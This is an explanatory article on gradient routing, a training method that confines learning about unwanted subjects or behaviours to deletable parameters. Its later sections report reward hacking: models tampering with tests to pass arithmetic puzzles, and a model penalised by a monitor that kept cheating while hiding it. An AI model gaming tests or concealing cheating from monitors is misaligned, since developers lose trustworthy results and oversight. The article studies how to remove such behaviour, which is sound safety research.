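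Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged but, on the backward pass, multiplies the gradient along each connection by a number α that depends on the training example. Setting α = 0 prevents the parameters behind that connection from learning from the example, while α = 1 lets them learn as usual. A gradient reversal layer also multiplies the gradient, using α = −λ for every example on the connection between encoder and discriminator. Gradient routing needs no discriminator because the labels set α directly.

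Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on an autoencoder that encoded images of handwritten digits as 32 numbers. They used images of 0 to 4 to train only the top half of the code and images of 5 to 9 to train only the bottom half, and added a penalty on large values in the code. They then trained new decoders to reconstruct all the digits from one half. The decoder given the bottom half reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same blur for every image of 0 to 4.

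Gradient routing isolates information without making the two halves of the representation independent. The bottom half doesn't reveal which low digit an image shows, but the blur shows that the digit is low. A discriminator trained to tell real codes from shuffled ones would easily detect this dependence, because shuffling would produce some codes in which both halves describe a digit and some in which neither does. Gradient routing therefore suits a developer who wants to be able to delete information, but it doesn't hide a variable from someone who has the whole representation.

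Cloud and colleagues routed far less data in a language model than they wanted to affect. They trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, when the next word was "California", only one coordinate of its internal vectors learned from it. That coordinate also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. They call this effect absorption.

A toy example shows how absorption could work. Suppose a model must output 1, and its output is a + b, where a comes from the part to be deleted and b from the rest. Labelled examples train only a, and bring it to 0.9. Unlabelled examples then train both a and b to correct the remaining error of 0.1. If a and b learn equally fast, each corrects half of it, so a ends at 0.95 and b at 0.05. Deleting a removes 95% of what the model learned. If the developer had instead filtered out the labelled examples and trained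 an ordinary model on the rest, the model would have learned the whole answer from the unlabelled ones.

Routing's advantage over filtering therefore depends on incomplete labels. Cloud and colleagues tested this by training a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories, with forests and trees as the subject to remove. When some forest stories were unlabeled, routing removed more than filtering did, even after further training on 64 of those stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

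They also tried a model of 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 words related to virology to a small part of the first eight layers. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on virology. A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text than before the deletion. Excluding the 20 routed words barely changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than those words.

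### Larger models and missing labels

Shilov and colleagues reduced the side effects by changing what the method blocks. The original version stops a gradient as it passes back through the activations, which also disturbs the updates to earlier layers. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for the general parameters when an example is about the unwanted subject. On some other examples, it switches off the removable parameters so the rest of the model learns to work without them.

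The general parameters still learned a little from unlabelled examples. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. When training on Wikipedia, the method needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to learn general subjects equally well.

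Roland and colleagues scaled routing to models with 5 billion parameters. They gave each layer a large core and four small removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. By choosing which modules to leave in, the developer can give each group of users a different model from a single training run.

A model's score on a subject is the share of ordinary training that would reach the same loss, so a fully trained model scores 1. At 800 million parameters, with labels on only half of the data, the average score on removed subjects was 0.60 for routing and 0.85 for filtering. Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English, so a model that has lost the subject can still have a fairly high score. With both methods, scores on removed subjects fell as models grew.

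With complete labels, routing scored about the same at every model size as a simpler method, which trains a core model without the four subjects and then adds a small adapter for each. Routing did better when several modules were active together, because the adapters then interfered with one another. Roland and colleagues ran the 2-billion and 5-billion models only once. They don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would undo the separation.

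The largest experiments concern behaviour instead of knowledge. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. They had a monitor that caught only some kinds of cheating. A model trained against a fixed detector may learn to hide a property from it without losing the property, and in their main experiment a model penalised for whatever the monitor flagged still cheated on about 26% of problems.

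GRAFT uses a monitor to decide which parameters learn from each attempt, and it does not change the reward. It adds two adapters to a trained model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the adapter that the developer will later delete, while unflagged attempts update both. Because a flag does not lower the reward, the model has no incentive to avoid the monitor.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model, using arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or by tampering with the tests. Deleting one adapter reduced the model's cheating from up to 38% of puzzles to almost none. On a version where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The drop in cheating depended on the routing, because when both adapters learned from every attempt, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles after one was deleted.

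The kinds of cheating that the monitor missed never developed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the removable adapter already earned the reward through detectable cheating, so other kinds offered no extra reward. That can't explain their result on Qwen3-32B, because that model learned from a fixed set of recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When prompted to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, whereas a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, most of the models cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the comparison was inconclusive. Each method had only one training run.

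Absorption is still a conjecture for models of this size. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the removable parameters, as the theory predicts, but Ward and colleagues saw no such clear separation in exploratory tests on small models. Routing fails if what the removable adapter learns doesn't carry over to undetected cheating, because deleting the adapter then leaves that cheating in place. Honest attempts update both adapters, so deletion can also remove some of the skill the developer wanted to keep.
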